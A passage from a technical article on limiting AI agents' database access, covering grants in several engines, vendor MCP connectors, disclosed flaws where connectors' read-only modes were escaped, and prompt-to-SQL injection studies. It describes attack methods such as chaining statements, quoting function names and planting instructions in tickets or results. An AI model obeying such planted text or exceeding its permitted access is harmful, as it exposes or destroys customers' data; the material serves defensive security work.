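      WHERE subject LIKE N''%'' + @t + N''%'' ORDER BY ticket_id'
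    + CASE @newest WHEN 1 THEN N' DESC' ELSE N'' END;
  EXEC sp_executesql @sql, N'@t nvarchar(100)', @t = @term;
```

The caller chooses between two fixed sort orders, and the search term is passed as a separate value, so this procedure is not vulnerable to SQL injection. If a later edit made it vulnerable, the injected SQL could read only two columns of one table.

EXECUTE AS can interfere with row-level security. Inside the procedure, and in any procedure it calls or trigger it fires, the functions that return the current user's name return ticket_reader instead of the caller's name. Rules that rely on those functions then hide every row or, under EXECUTE AS OWNER, may show them all.

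Signing the procedure avoids this. The administrator creates a certificate (a pair of cryptographic keys), signs the procedure with it, creates a user from the certificate and grants that user the missing permission. According to Microsoft's *Signing Stored Procedures in SQL Server (ADO.NET)*, SQL Server adds the certificate user's permissions to the caller's while the procedure runs, without changing the caller's identity. The added permission covers SQL assembled at run time but not other procedures or triggers that programmers have written.

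SQL Server also removes the signature whenever someone changes the procedure. The agent keeps EXECUTE, but the extra permission is gone until an administrator signs the new version. Re-signing gives the administrator a chance to review the change, which PostgreSQL's CREATE OR REPLACE does not. Sommarskog prefers signing to EXECUTE AS in most cases and publishes a script that automates it. A team that runs the script after every change without reading the code loses that chance for review.

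### Schema-wide grants and fixed identities

A new SQL Server procedure is closed to ordinary roles, so the administrator has no default grant to PUBLIC to revoke. The usual way to lose this advantage is a grant on the whole schema:

```sql
GRANT EXECUTE ON SCHEMA::agent_api TO shop_agent;
```

Microsoft's *Grant Permissions on a Stored Procedure* states that a schema-wide grant covers all procedures that "exist, or will exist" in the schema. If a programmer later adds issue_refund to agent_api for the staff website, the agent can call it immediately. A schema-wide grant is reasonable only if everyone who can add procedures to the schema knows that it is reserved for the agent.

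Permission to create procedures is even more dangerous. A company might let a reporting agent write its own procedures in a schema called reports. The schema's owner, not the agent, owns those procedures. If that owner is dbo, chaining gives the procedures access to every table dbo owns, including tables on which the agent has an explicit DENY, as Microsoft's *GRANT Schema Permissions (Transact-SQL)* warns. Sommarskog describes the same problem with human developers and solves it by making the developers' group the schema's owner, which breaks the chain.

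No grant in SQL Server can limit the agent to one customer's orders. The syntax in Microsoft's *GRANT Object Permissions (Transact-SQL)* has a place for an object and its columns but none for argument values. SQL Server does, however, offer a session value that raw SQL cannot overwrite:

```sql
EXEC sp_set_session_context 'customer_id', 7, @read_only = 1;
```

The connector runs this before it passes on anything from the agent. The lookup, or a row-level security rule on the table, then compares each order's customer with the stored value. SQL Server clears the value when the connector reuses the connection for someone else. PostgreSQL has no equivalent lock for an ordinary session setting.

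### MySQL: definer's rights by default

In MySQL, another widely used relational database, procedures have definer's rights unless the programmer chooses otherwise. A narrow owner account looks like this:

```sql
CREATE USER 'shop_api'@'localhost' ACCOUNT LOCK;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, status) ON shop.orders TO 'shop_api'@'localhost';

CREATE DEFINER = 'shop_api'@'localhost'
  PROCEDURE agent_api.get_order_status(IN p_order_id BIGINT)
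  SQL SECURITY DEFINER
  SELECT status FROM shop.orders WHERE order_id = p_order_id;

GRANT EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE agent_api.get_order_status
  TO 'shop_api'@'localhost', 'shop_agent'@'localhost';
```

The lock prevents logins as shop_api, but its procedures still work. shop_api needs EXECUTE as well as its table rights, because MySQL's *Stored Object Access Control* requires a definer to have both. MySQL does not automatically grant EXECUTE on a new procedure to all accounts, so only its creator and accounts with EXECUTE on the whole schema or server can run it.

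The prefix in p_order_id distinguishes the parameter from the column. If they had the same name, MySQL would read both sides of the comparison as the parameter. The condition would then be true for every row, and one call would return the status of every order in the shop.

The most common mistake is leaving out the DEFINER clause. The definer is then whoever created the procedure, often an administrator, and the procedure runs with that person's rights no matter who calls it. This includes any dynamic SQL the procedure assembles, so an unsafe ticket search created by an administrator would give the agent the administrator's access to the data. PostgreSQL behaves the same way, whereas in SQL Server dynamic SQL breaks the ownership chain, which protects against this.

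The MySQL manual recommends using invoker's rights wherever possible, so that only users with suitable permissions can use a procedure. For an agent, this would undo the restriction, because shop_agent would need SELECT on the orders table and could then query it directly. The manual also recommends giving the definer only the rights the procedure needs, which suits an agent much better.

In MySQL, triggers and scheduled events always run with their definer's rights, and no EXECUTE grant controls them. If an administrator created a trigger on the tickets table, each reply the agent adds runs that trigger with the administrator's rights. An audit of the agent's procedures therefore has to include the triggers on every table those procedures change.

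A procedure fails if its definer account no longer exists. If someone later creates an account with the same name for another purpose, the procedure works again and runs with the new account's rights. MySQL refuses to drop or create accounts in ways that would cause this, unless the administrator has a special privilege to override the check.

### Oracle: packages and what PUBLIC can execute

Oracle Database also gives procedures definer's rights by default. The clause AUTHID DEFINER states the default openly, and AUTHID CURRENT_USER selects invoker's rights.

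```sql
GRANT READ ON shop.orders TO shop_api;

CREATE FUNCTION shop_api.get_order_status(p_order_id NUMBER)
  RETURN VARCHAR2 AUTHID DEFINER AS
  v_status VARCHAR2(30);
BEGIN
  SELECT status INTO v_status FROM shop.orders
  WHERE order_id = p_order_id;
  RETURN v_status;
END;
/
GRANT EXECUTE ON shop_api.get_order_status TO shop_agent;
```

An administrator has to grant the table privilege to shop_api directly, because Oracle disables privileges that the owner has only through a role while a definer's-rights procedure runs. This often puzzles programmers whose query works when they type it but fails inside a procedure. The rule also keeps the procedure from gaining privileges that someone adds to a role for other reasons. Ordinary Oracle grants cannot restrict reading to certain columns, so hiding order totals from shop_api requires a view without them. SQL assembled at run time runs with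 the owner's privileges, as in MySQL.

Oracle programmers usually collect procedures in packages, and EXECUTE applies to a package as a whole. If get_order_status and issue_refund are both public procedures in the orders_pkg package, an agent that can run one can also run the other, along with any public procedure that a later version adds. The agent therefore needs a separate package containing only the procedures it should be able to run.

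In Oracle, PUBLIC cannot execute a new procedure or package by default, but it can execute many of the packages that Oracle supplies. These include UTL_HTTP, which makes web requests from the database server, and UTL_SMTP, which sends mail. If shop_agent can run raw SQL, it can call them without a grant of its own. Since version 11g, such a call has needed an entry in a network access list to reach another computer, so it normally fails. But if an administrator has opened network access to every role for another application, the agent can send data out. Revoking PUBLIC's execute privilege on the packages prevents this, but applications that rely on that privilege stop working until they receive their own grants.

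### Neo4j: ordinary and boosted procedures

Neo4j is a graph database. It stores nodes, such as a customer and an order, and the relationships between them, and its query language is called Cypher. Programmers write custom procedures in Java and install them on the server. An administrator of the Enterprise Edition, the one with roles and privileges, could expose a procedure called shop.getOrderStatus like this:

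```cypher
REVOKE EXECUTE PROCEDURE * ON DBMS FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE PROCEDURE shop.getOrderStatus ON DBMS TO shop_agent;
GRANT EXECUTE BOOSTED PROCEDURE shop.getOrderStatus ON DBMS TO shop_agent;
```

Neo4j lets PUBLIC run every procedure by default, so the second line adds nothing without the first. The first line also removes other roles' access, so the administrator has to grant back what they need. User-defined functions have separate privileges with the same default, so the administrator has to restrict them the same way.

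In Neo4j, EXECUTE PROCEDURE alone gives invoker's rights, meaning the procedure runs with the caller's own privileges. Neo4j's *Procedure and user-defined function privileges* illustrates this with a procedure that draws a map of the database. A caller who may see only two kinds of node and one kind of relationship gets a map of just those. If shop_agent, which isn't allowed to see any data, called getOrderStatus, the procedure would find no orders.

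The third line also grants EXECUTE BOOSTED PROCEDURE, which gives the caller full privileges while the procedure runs, so the map shows every node and relationship. Neo4j has no equivalent of shop_api, an owner with a few rights of its own. A procedure runs with either the caller's privileges or full privileges, so a boosted one resembles a PostgreSQL function owned by a superuser. The main remaining limit is in the procedure's Java code, which declares whether it reads or writes. If the code declares that the procedure only reads, Neo4j stops it from changing data.

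A boosted procedure that builds Cypher from its arguments can expose the whole graph. Some procedures in add-on libraries accept a complete query as an argument, so boosting one of them exposes the graph even without a programming mistake. The administrator can avoid boosting by letting shop_agent read two properties of order nodes, but an agent with raw Cypher access could then list every order.

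Grants in Neo4j also accept name patterns, where an asterisk matches any run of characters. A grant on `shop.get*` covers getOrderStatus and would also cover a getCustomerAddress procedure installed later. This is the same risk as a schema-wide grant in SQL Server, and the consequences are worse if the pattern is in a boosted grant. An agent's grants should list each procedure by its full name.

### Vendors' products for agents

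Database vendors now offer ready-made connectors for agents. Some of their restrictions are in the database, but others are only in the connector and no longer apply if an attacker bypasses it.

Microsoft's SQL MCP Server belongs mostly to the second group. It is part of Data API builder, an open-source tool that publishes tables, views and procedures according to a configuration file. The model never writes SQL. It chooses among seven general tools, such as read_records and execute_entity, and the connector builds the query. Version 2.0, which Microsoft put into public preview in March 2026, can also present a stored procedure as a tool of its own:

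```
dab add GetOrderStatus \
  --source agent_api.get_order_status \
  --source.type "stored-procedure" \
  --permissions "authenticated:execute" \
  --mcp.custom-tool true
```

"Authenticated" here is a role in the connector, not in SQL Server. According to Microsoft's *Configure custom MCP tools for stored procedures*, a caller without the right connector role does not see the tool and gets an error if it tries to call the tool. The connector logs in to the database under its own identity, which the administrator should still set to shop_agent in case the connector has a flaw.

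Some of the connector's convenience features widen access without making it obvious. Objects have no permissions by default, but Microsoft's *What's new in Data API builder version 2.0 (March 2026)* (2026) describes patterns that publish every matching table, including new matches found each time the connector starts. One of its examples lets anonymous callers read nearly every table in the dbo schema, including tables created later. Roles with no settings of their own also inherit the permissions given to anonymous callers. A command that prints each role's effective permissions helps to catch unintended access.

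The database can enforce more of the restrictions itself if it can identify the user. When the connector logs in with a password or an application identity, every user shares the same login. Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a third arrangement, On-Behalf-Of, in which the connector exchanges the user's sign-in token for a database token and connects as that user. SQL Server then applies that person's own permissions and records the name in its audit log. This suits staff, who already have accounts in Microsoft's directory service, better than a web shop's customers. However, if an employee has wide database rights, the connection has them too, and only the connector's settings limit the agent to fewer operations.

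For customers, the connector can filter rows in two ways that look alike in the configuration. Microsoft's *Implement row-level security with session context in Data API builder* distinguishes a policy that the connector turns into a WHERE clause from a session value that SQL Server's own row-level security uses. If a flaw lets the agent send its own query, only the second method still filters rows, and only if the session value is locked.

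Oracle AI Database 26ai includes Oracle Deep Data Security, which controls each end user's access within the database. For each request, it identifies the end user, the user's data roles, and the rows, columns and operations those roles permit, as Akkus explains. The application presents one token for itself and one for the user. According to Oracle's *End-User Security Context*, the database validates both tokens and then applies the user's limits to all SQL in the session. An agent with raw SQL access can write any query but gets only the rows its user may see.

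Unlike EXECUTE grants, this feature restricts which rows the agent can access, but it does not confine the agent to named operations. Oracle promotes it as a safeguard against prompt injection, and it does prevent a manipulated agent from reading data its user may not read. But if a support worker may read every customer's address, an instruction planted in a ticket can still make the worker's agent read them all.

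Google's version keeps the query free and fixes one value in it. AlloyDB, Google's PostgreSQL-compatible database, has parameterized secure views, which Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* recommends for untrusted queries, including those a model has translated from ordinary language. For the shop, such a view could be:

```sql
CREATE VIEW agent_api.my_orders WITH (security_barrier) AS
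SELECT order_id, status FROM shop.orders
WHERE customer_id = $@app_end_userid;
```

The role can use the view but not the table. Google Cloud's *Secure and control access to application data using parameterized secure views* shows a direct query on the table failing with "permission denied". The same role reads the view through a function that takes the query text and the user's number as separate arguments, and the database enforces the filter whatever the query.

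The arrangement works only if the connector supplies the number. If the agent could call the function itself, it could enter any customer's number. Google's *alloydb-ai-nl Tool*, the documentation for a connector that uses these views, strongly recommends taking the value from the user's login or fixing it in advance, because parameters set in those ways are hidden from the model.

### The engines compared

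The table describes procedures that a site's own programmers add, under each engine's default settings.

| Engine | Who may call a new procedure | Whose rights apply | SQL assembled at run time | Can a grant limit arguments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Everyone, through PUBLIC | Caller's; owner's if the programmer chooses | Same rights as the procedure | No |
| SQL Server | Its owner and roles with wider grants | Caller's, with no check on objects of the same owner | Caller's rights, unless EXECUTE AS or a signature adds more | No |
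| MySQL | Its creator and accounts with wider grants | Definer's | Definer's rights | No |
| Oracle | Its owner and roles with wider grants | Owner's, without those from group roles | Owner's rights | No |
| Neo4j | Everyone, through PUBLIC | Caller's; full privileges if boosted | Same rights as the procedure | No |

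## Database connectors whose read-only mode could be escaped

Many published connectors log in to the database through an account with wide rights and rely on their own read-only mode to stop the agent from changing anything. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers escaped that mode in connectors from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and several smaller projects. Most of these connectors give the agent raw SQL access, so once a statement gets past the connector, only the account's privileges limit what it can do. An attacker would have gained far less if the connector had used shop_agent or an equally narrow account in another engine.

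### Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released a small MCP server for PostgreSQL in November 2024 as a reference implementation. Its query tool accepted any SQL text. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) sets out how the server handled each call:

1. It took a connection from a pool, a set of open connections that successive calls share.
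2. It opened a read-only transaction.
3. It sent the agent's text to PostgreSQL.
4. It rolled the transaction back and returned the connection to the pool.

PostgreSQL enforces read-only transactions, so a command to delete all the tables fails inside one. However, the protection lasts only as long as the transaction, and the agent could end the transaction. The library that the server used accepts several statements in one string, separated by semicolons, so an attacker could send a string whose first statement closed the transaction and whose second did the damage. The server's rollback then had no effect except a PostgreSQL warning that no transaction was open. In Datadog's example, a chatbot user pretends to be preparing a migration and asks the agent to run such a string unchanged, which deletes every table.

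Datadog calls this SQL injection. The term fits even though the tool is supposed to run any SQL, because the attacker breaks out of the transaction that the server had wrapped around the query.

If the server had logged in as shop_agent, PostgreSQL would have refused the deletion with or without the transaction. Escaping the transaction would have let the attacker run one more operation on the shop's data, add_ticket_reply, which the role is allowed to call but which fails in a read-only transaction because it writes to a table.

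Datadog describes a second attack that a narrow role would not have stopped. Session settings stay in effect after the call that changes them, and the next call may get the same connection from the pool. An attacker can set the statement timeout to one millisecond, which makes other people's queries on that connection fail. By default the pool discards a connection only after it has been idle for ten seconds, so on a busy site the changed setting may persist for a long time.

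The patched server addresses both attacks by sending the query text as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single statement, and by closing the connection after every call.

Few users received that fix. A researcher had reported the flaw eight days after the first release, and Datadog Security Labs independently reported it, with a patch, on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, released the fix on 9 April, the day Datadog sent it. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, along with other servers it considered unready for production, but the package on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, stayed unpatched. In August 2025, a month after Anthropic had marked the package as deprecated, it still had 21,000 downloads a week. The number of installations was probably much smaller, because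 automated builds download the same package repeatedly.

### AWS Labs and its lists of forbidden inputs

AWS Labs' open-source PostgreSQL connector is read-only unless the operator starts it with an option that allows writes. It searches each statement for words that indicate a change before passing it on. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes the flaw in this check as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, and HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* works out what the list had missed from the repaired version.

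The connector's list of blocked terms included SET, the command that changes a session setting, but not set_config, a built-in function that does the same thing from inside a SELECT. The connector searched for SET as a whole word, so it didn't match set_config, where the underscore counts as part of the word. The search also missed function names in double quotation marks, which PostgreSQL accepts, and the dblink functions, which connect to other databases.

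In PostgreSQL, turning off the row_security setting makes a query fail where a row rule would have filtered its results. Only a role already exempt from the rules sees every row. HOL therefore overstates the danger when it writes that an agent could defeat row-level security by using set_config to turn the setting off. HOL also names session_replication_role, which can switch off ordinary triggers, but by default only a superuser may change it. The flaw is more dangerous when an application's row rules read the customer's number from an ordinary session setting, because any role can overwrite that number.

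AWS disclosed a more serious flaw five days later. PostgreSQL's COPY command can pass rows to a program on the database server. PostgreSQL allows this even in a read-only transaction because the command only reads from the database, and the connector's filter didn't block it either. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), an attacker could use the command to run operating system commands on the server while the connector was in its default read-only mode. This worked only if the company ran its own PostgreSQL server and the connector's role was a superuser or belonged to pg_execute_server_program, the group whose members may run programs there.

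An attacker can exploit either flaw without access to the connector by planting SQL in content that an authorised user later submits.

A connector logged in as shop_agent could not have started a program, because the role is neither a superuser nor a member of that group. It could still have called set_config. It could not have called the dblink functions if the administrator had revoked PUBLIC's EXECUTE privilege on them, as in the shop's setup.

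In both bulletins, AWS calls a dedicated role with only the necessary privileges "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit on any SQL it receives. It warns against connecting as a superuser or as the main administrative account, which can bypass row-level security and read stored credentials. But its setup for read-only use is much looser than the shop's. It grants SELECT on the schemas the agent needs, which in the shop would include every customer's address. It also makes the role's transactions read-only by default, but the agent can turn that setting off, so it is the role's lack of write privileges that actually prevents writes.

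AWS Labs connectors for other database engines had similar flaws. In the MySQL connector, a comment inside a statement could hide it from the read-only check. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) says that the mode is a "best-effort safeguard" and that the effective boundary is the MySQL user's permissions. In Amazon DocumentDB, which stores documents instead of tables, a query is a series of stages. AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) reports that the connector's read-only mode allowed two kinds of stage that write their results into the database. Neither escape could have changed data if the connector had used an account without write permission.

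AWS fixed the PostgreSQL connector about ten weeks before it announced the flaws. HOL dates the repaired version, 1.1.7, to 25 June 2026, and AWS published its first bulletin on 4 September. Operators who update only after a security notice ran the old filter during that time, protected only by the database role's privileges.

### Checks on how a statement begins

Some connectors checked mainly how a query began. A server published by ExecuteAutomation accepted any query that began with "select". OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025) describes how an attacker could get past this check by adding a second statement after a semicolon, or by writing a genuine SELECT that calls a function with side effects. In the advisory's test, the caller listed the current sessions, found one with a long-running query and ended it with a built-in function.

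Under shop_agent, a second statement that tried to change a table would have failed, but one that ended other customers' sessions would still have worked, because those sessions share the role.

ProxySQL, a program that distributes queries among MySQL servers, offers agents a tool called run_sql_readonly. Sawicki explains in *CVE-2026-48774* that the tool checked the first keyword and searched the text for forbidden fragments, then sent everything over a connection that accepted several statements at once. Sawicki followed a harmless SELECT with a command to rename a table, which the forbidden fragments did not cover. The tool returned only the SELECT's result, so the answer looked normal even though the table had been renamed. The next call failed because unread results were still waiting on the connection.

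A MySQL account with EXECUTE on three procedures could not have renamed the table. Sawicki accepts that the damage depends on the account but still counts the bypass as a vulnerability, since the caller had permission to use a read-only tool and nothing more. This is reasonable because an operator may have given ProxySQL a broad account for its other tools. In that case, the read-only tool should have its own login.

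The same mistakes recur elsewhere. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) attributes the escapes that Hildebrand found (*How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, 2026) to incomplete lists of forbidden words, weak validation of statements, and arguments pasted into SQL. Some of the lists omitted SET, which can change a user's password in certain engines. A narrow role would not prevent that, since an account can often change its own password.

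### Why better parsing did not settle the matter

The connector Postgres MCP Pro has a restricted mode that parses each query into a tree, allows only listed element types and functions, and runs the query in a read-only transaction. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026), the check on function names did not cover functions in the FROM clause, where a function's output takes the place of a table.

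The person who found the gap described a test of it in a GitHub report. The connector blocked a query that called PostgreSQL's file-reading function in the usual position. When the same function was in the FROM clause, the query returned the server's list of user accounts. The read-only transaction didn't prevent this, because reading a file changes nothing. The test used PostgreSQL's default superuser, and the GitHub report recommends a role without the right to read server files as a second safeguard. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* listed no fixed version as of 3 December 2026.

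The SQL agent in Langroid, a framework for building agents, allowed only SELECT statements and searched their text for the names of dangerous functions. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54760* (2026), the search matched a name only when an opening parenthesis came directly after it. PostgreSQL also accepts the name in quotation marks or with a comment before the parenthesis, so calls written in those ways passed the search.

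The role shop_agent would have received a permission error in each of these cases, because PUBLIC does not have EXECUTE on the functions that read server files. PostgreSQL checks that privilege after it has worked out which function the query refers to, so the spelling and position of the reference do not matter. A filter in the connector examines the text earlier, so it has to interpret every query exactly as PostgreSQL does. A list of permitted functions works better than a list of forbidden ones when a new version adds functions, but the filter still has to find every call.

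Filters are a useful second layer because they can reject some things that grants cannot, such as changes to ordinary session settings. AWS recommends using a filter and a narrow role together. The most dependable connector-side measures leave enforcement to the database. A prepared statement is one example, because PostgreSQL itself rejects a second command. Tiger Data's *Best practices for AI agents* describes another for the company's hosted databases, where the operator switches on a read-only mode that the session cannot leave and the server rejects all writes. Tiger Data also suggests a dedicated read-only role, which applies however the agent connects.

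### An unchecked argument in Apache Doris

Fixed-call access avoids the problem of filtering SQL only if the connector keeps arguments separate from commands. The security company Akamai used an AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers and described flaws in three, including the server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data.

The Doris server authenticated users, assigned each a clearance level and validated the query. But no check covered the database name, one of five parameters taken by the function that ran the query. The server put that name in front of the query to form the final SQL, so an attacker could enter whole commands as a database name. The validator also examined only the first part of the text. Apache issued a patch in December 2025, about a month after Akamai's report.

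The injected commands ran with whatever rights the server's account had in Doris. An account as restricted as shop_agent would have limited them to the few operations it was allowed. The connector's own clearance levels could not limit them because the commands had already passed those checks.

Mistakes of this type are common. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected known flaws in MCP software and found that insufficient input validation was the most common root cause, ahead of access-control errors and gaps in the protocol.

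### Connectors that let anyone in

Akamai's second case was a connector for Apache Pinot, a database for live data such as user activity. When the operator made it available over HTTP, it listened on every network interface and required no login. It checked only that queries began with the word SELECT, so anyone who could reach the connector could read any table. The vulnerability received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Akamai writes that the vulnerability could lead to a full takeover of the database, although the queries Akamai describes only read data. StarTree, the company behind the connector, added a login option two weeks after Akamai contacted it.

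Alibaba's connector for its hosted databases has a tool that searches stored table descriptions, again without requiring a login. Alibaba declined to change it. A narrow role would have made little difference, because the tool answers from an index that already contains the descriptions. *CVE-2025-56404* (2025) records a similar lack of user validation in version 0.1.0 of the connector for MariaDB, a relative of MySQL.

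*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 MCP servers reachable from the internet and found an authentication weakness in 380. The sample covers MCP servers in general and leaves out those on private networks, so it does not give a rate for database connectors.

If a connector that required no login used the shop_agent role, a stranger could read every open ticket, look up any order's status and write replies that customers would take for the shop's own, but could not read the payment tokens. Database grants cannot prevent this, because the stranger and the agent would use the same role.

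### What fixed calls remove

The table compares two incomplete defences. In the middle column, the connector accepts raw SQL but logs in as shop_agent. In the right-hand column, it makes only fixed calls to the three functions but logs in as a superuser.

| Attempt | Raw SQL, narrow role | Fixed calls, broad role |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the tables | Refused by the database | No tool for it |
| Read files on the server | Refused by the database | No tool for it |
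| Shorten the timeout on a shared connection | Succeeds | No tool for it |
| End other customers' sessions | Succeeds | No tool for it |
| Exploit an argument that the connector pastes into SQL | Gains nothing beyond raw SQL as shop_agent | Full control of the database |
| Use a connector that has no login | Whatever shop_agent may do | The three functions |

Fixed calls remove most of the risks that remain under a narrow role, and the role limits the damage when a programmer makes the mistake found in Doris.

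Many companies choose raw SQL anyway. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that official servers often provide generic tools, such as Snowflake's tool for running arbitrary SQL, so a company that wants safer operations has to build and maintain its own connector. Datadog adds that agents often need open-ended tools to be useful. An analyst's assistant does need them, but a support agent with three known jobs doesn't need to write SQL.

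## Experiments with models that write SQL: which defences held

Researchers at the University of Lisbon built an assistant that wrote its own SQL, attacked it and then tested defences (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, 2025). They used models from 2023, so the success rates are out of date, but the attacks still show what database permissions can and can't stop.

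### Attacks on a job board

The test application was a small job board with a chatbot. The chatbot's login could read and change everything in the PostgreSQL database, which had a table of users, with their email addresses and phone numbers, and a table of job postings. LangChain, a popular framework for building such assistants, passed each question to the model, ran the SQL that came back and had the model turn the result into an answer.

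The researchers tried each of seven attacks 20 times on GPT-3.5. They used two versions of the chatbot, one limited to a single query per question and one that could run several. They did not test database roles, so the table's last column is an inference from PostgreSQL's rules.

| Attack | Success, single query | Success, several queries | Defence that stopped it | Would a login that can only read stop it? |
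|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Query checking | Yes |
| Change records | 100% | 100% | Query checking | Yes |
| List the whole users table | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading | No |
| Delete a table although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Query checking | Yes |
| Read another user's data although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading | No |
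| Falsify an answer through planted text | 100% | 60% | Second model | No |
| Change a user's email address through planted text | Not possible | 100% | Query checking, second model | Yes |

In the fifth attack, the prompt contained the logged-in user's number and told the model to return only that user's data. An earlier version of the paper, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), shows the resulting SQL. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that required the user number to be both 2 and 1, which no row could satisfy. But when user 1 claimed to be user 2, the model left out the condition with the real number. The rule and the false claim were both text in the same prompt.

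The other six models were GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to run the version with several queries. All the attacks on restricted prompts worked on the remaining four, except that the last one only partly succeeded on PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They changed the email address but then revealed the attack in the answer or got stuck in a loop. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. In the 2023 version of the paper, the researchers could not get it to change the email address, but they had succeeded by the final version.

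Two hired security analysts also attacked five open-source applications, each with up to three hours per application. They succeeded in 22 of the 23 feasible combinations of application, model and attack. Some other combinations were impossible because of how the application worked. One application blocked all writes to the database, whatever the model produced, and another ran exactly one query per question, so planted text could not trigger a second.

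Newer systems still have these problems. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 3,075 tests, mostly on six systems that analyse data on request, including commercial services from Databricks and Google. They looked for eight weaknesses, and each system had at least five. One is a shared database login that can read more than the person asking is allowed to see. In the paper's example, a user asks for a description of every tax table with some sample rows, and gets taxpayers' personal records. Another weakness appears in long sessions, when query results push the rules out of the model's context and the agent grants a request it had refused at the start. The eight weaknesses also include slow queries and misleading data, so the results can't be compared directly with the 2023 rates.

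### Four defences and their costs

Pedro and colleagues wrote four defences as extensions to LangChain.

Query checking parses the model's SQL and lets only SELECT statements through. It stopped every forbidden write in the tests and added 0.7 milliseconds per query. Like the connectors' filters, it still allows a SELECT that calls a function that changes something.

Query rewriting replaces each mention of a sensitive table with a smaller query that contains only the current user's rows. If user 5 asks for everyone's email address, the database receives this:

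```sql
SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias;
```

Rewriting the query took 1.87 milliseconds on average and defeated the false claim of identity. The number 5 comes from the web application's login, so nothing the user types in the chat can change it. However, the rewriting code has to find every way a query can reach the table, including through views and functions.

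With preloading, the application fetches the user's data beforehand and puts it in the prompt, so the model has less need to query the database. Longer prompts cost more and take longer to process, so the method only suits small amounts of data. It is also weaker than the table suggests, because a manipulated model can still send queries unless the application removes that ability.

The last defence is a second model that checks the query results for planted instructions. In a first test, it caught all 60 of the analysts' planted prompts and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. On a larger set of 1,120 malicious prompts, it caught 99.55%, missing about five. Each check took roughly 0.43 seconds, far longer than the other defences but hardly noticeable in a chat. The analysts wrote their prompts to fool the assistant, not the second model, so an attacker who knew about the second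 model would probably do better.

The researchers considered restricting the login with database roles but left this out because they wanted defences that fit inside the framework. They had no evidence against roles, and they advise developers to give the model the lowest privileges it needs. A login without write privileges would have stopped all four attacks that changed data, without any query parsing. It would not have stopped the other three. If one login serves every user, it must be able to read every user's rows, and the database cannot tell which user is asking.

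### Can a model respect a role's permissions?

Two benchmarks have tested whether newer models can fill this gap when the prompt lists what the user may see. Both used ordinary questions and no attacker.

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) built the tests in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* from Spider and BIRD, two standard collections of questions with matching SQL. They gave each database four roles, from full access down to a few harmless tables, which produced about 55,000 test cases. Each model had to write the query if the role's permissions allowed it, and refuse otherwise. They tested GPT-4o-mini and three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

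The researchers compared three designs. In the first, one model decided whether to allow the request and wrote the query in a single step. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the permissions. In the third, they trained a model on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. They scored the decisions with F1, which combines two kinds of error into a number from 0 to 1. With no examples in the prompt, the separate check raised GPT-4o-mini's score on BIRD from 0.70 to 0.85. The trained model, Mistral 7B, scored 0.93 on Spider, the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.66 on BIRD.

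Longer lists of permissions caused more mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote and checked the queries, the reported share of wrongly allowed queries on BIRD rose from 5.5% with short lists (2,700 characters on average) to 33% with long ones (22,700). On the same reading of the figures, the model wrongly refused only 1 or 2% of queries.

It is not certain whether the 33% were leaks or wrong refusals. Klisura and colleagues describe their precision and recall scores as measures of refusal, which would make the 33% wrong refusals, but the scores match the reported leaks only if they measure permission. Either way, the share of wrong decisions rose from about 7% to about 34%.

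Mistral 7B sometimes answered "Access Denied" but then wrote the forbidden query. A connector that searches the reply for SQL would still run the query.

In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, some of them much stronger. Their benchmark adds a third collection, LiveSQLBench, which has larger databases and includes tasks that change data. A language model generated plausible roles for each of 53 databases, and four people with database experience reviewed them. The roles' permissions cover individual columns and operations. Each tested model received the role's permissions in its prompt and could either write SQL or refuse.

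The table gives results for five of the models. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of all requests on which the model broke the rules, either by answering a request it should have refused or by writing SQL that used something forbidden. The second is the percentage it wrongly refused.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 10.5 / 0.7 | 17.8 / 4.5 |
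| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 / 3.0 | 7.7 / 1.8 | 13.3 / 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1 / 2.4 | 8.8 / 1.4 | 26.8 / 6.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 / 10.4 | 29.7 / 5.1 | 25.4 / 12.2 |
| Snowflake Arctic R1 7B | 48.7 / 0.1 | 65.1 / 0.1 | 82.0 / 0.3 |

The models should have refused about 47% of the cases in Spider, 65% in BIRD and 76% in LiveSQLBench. The Snowflake model, trained specifically to write SQL, ignored the permissions almost completely.

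On BIRD, GPT-5-mini broke the rules about 194 times in 1,534 requests, but only about 69 of those (4.5% of all requests) were attempts to read forbidden data. A database with matching grants would have rejected them. In the other 126 or so cases, the model used only permitted columns to answer a slightly different question when it should have refused. A database would run those queries without exposing forbidden data, though the user might get a misleading answer.

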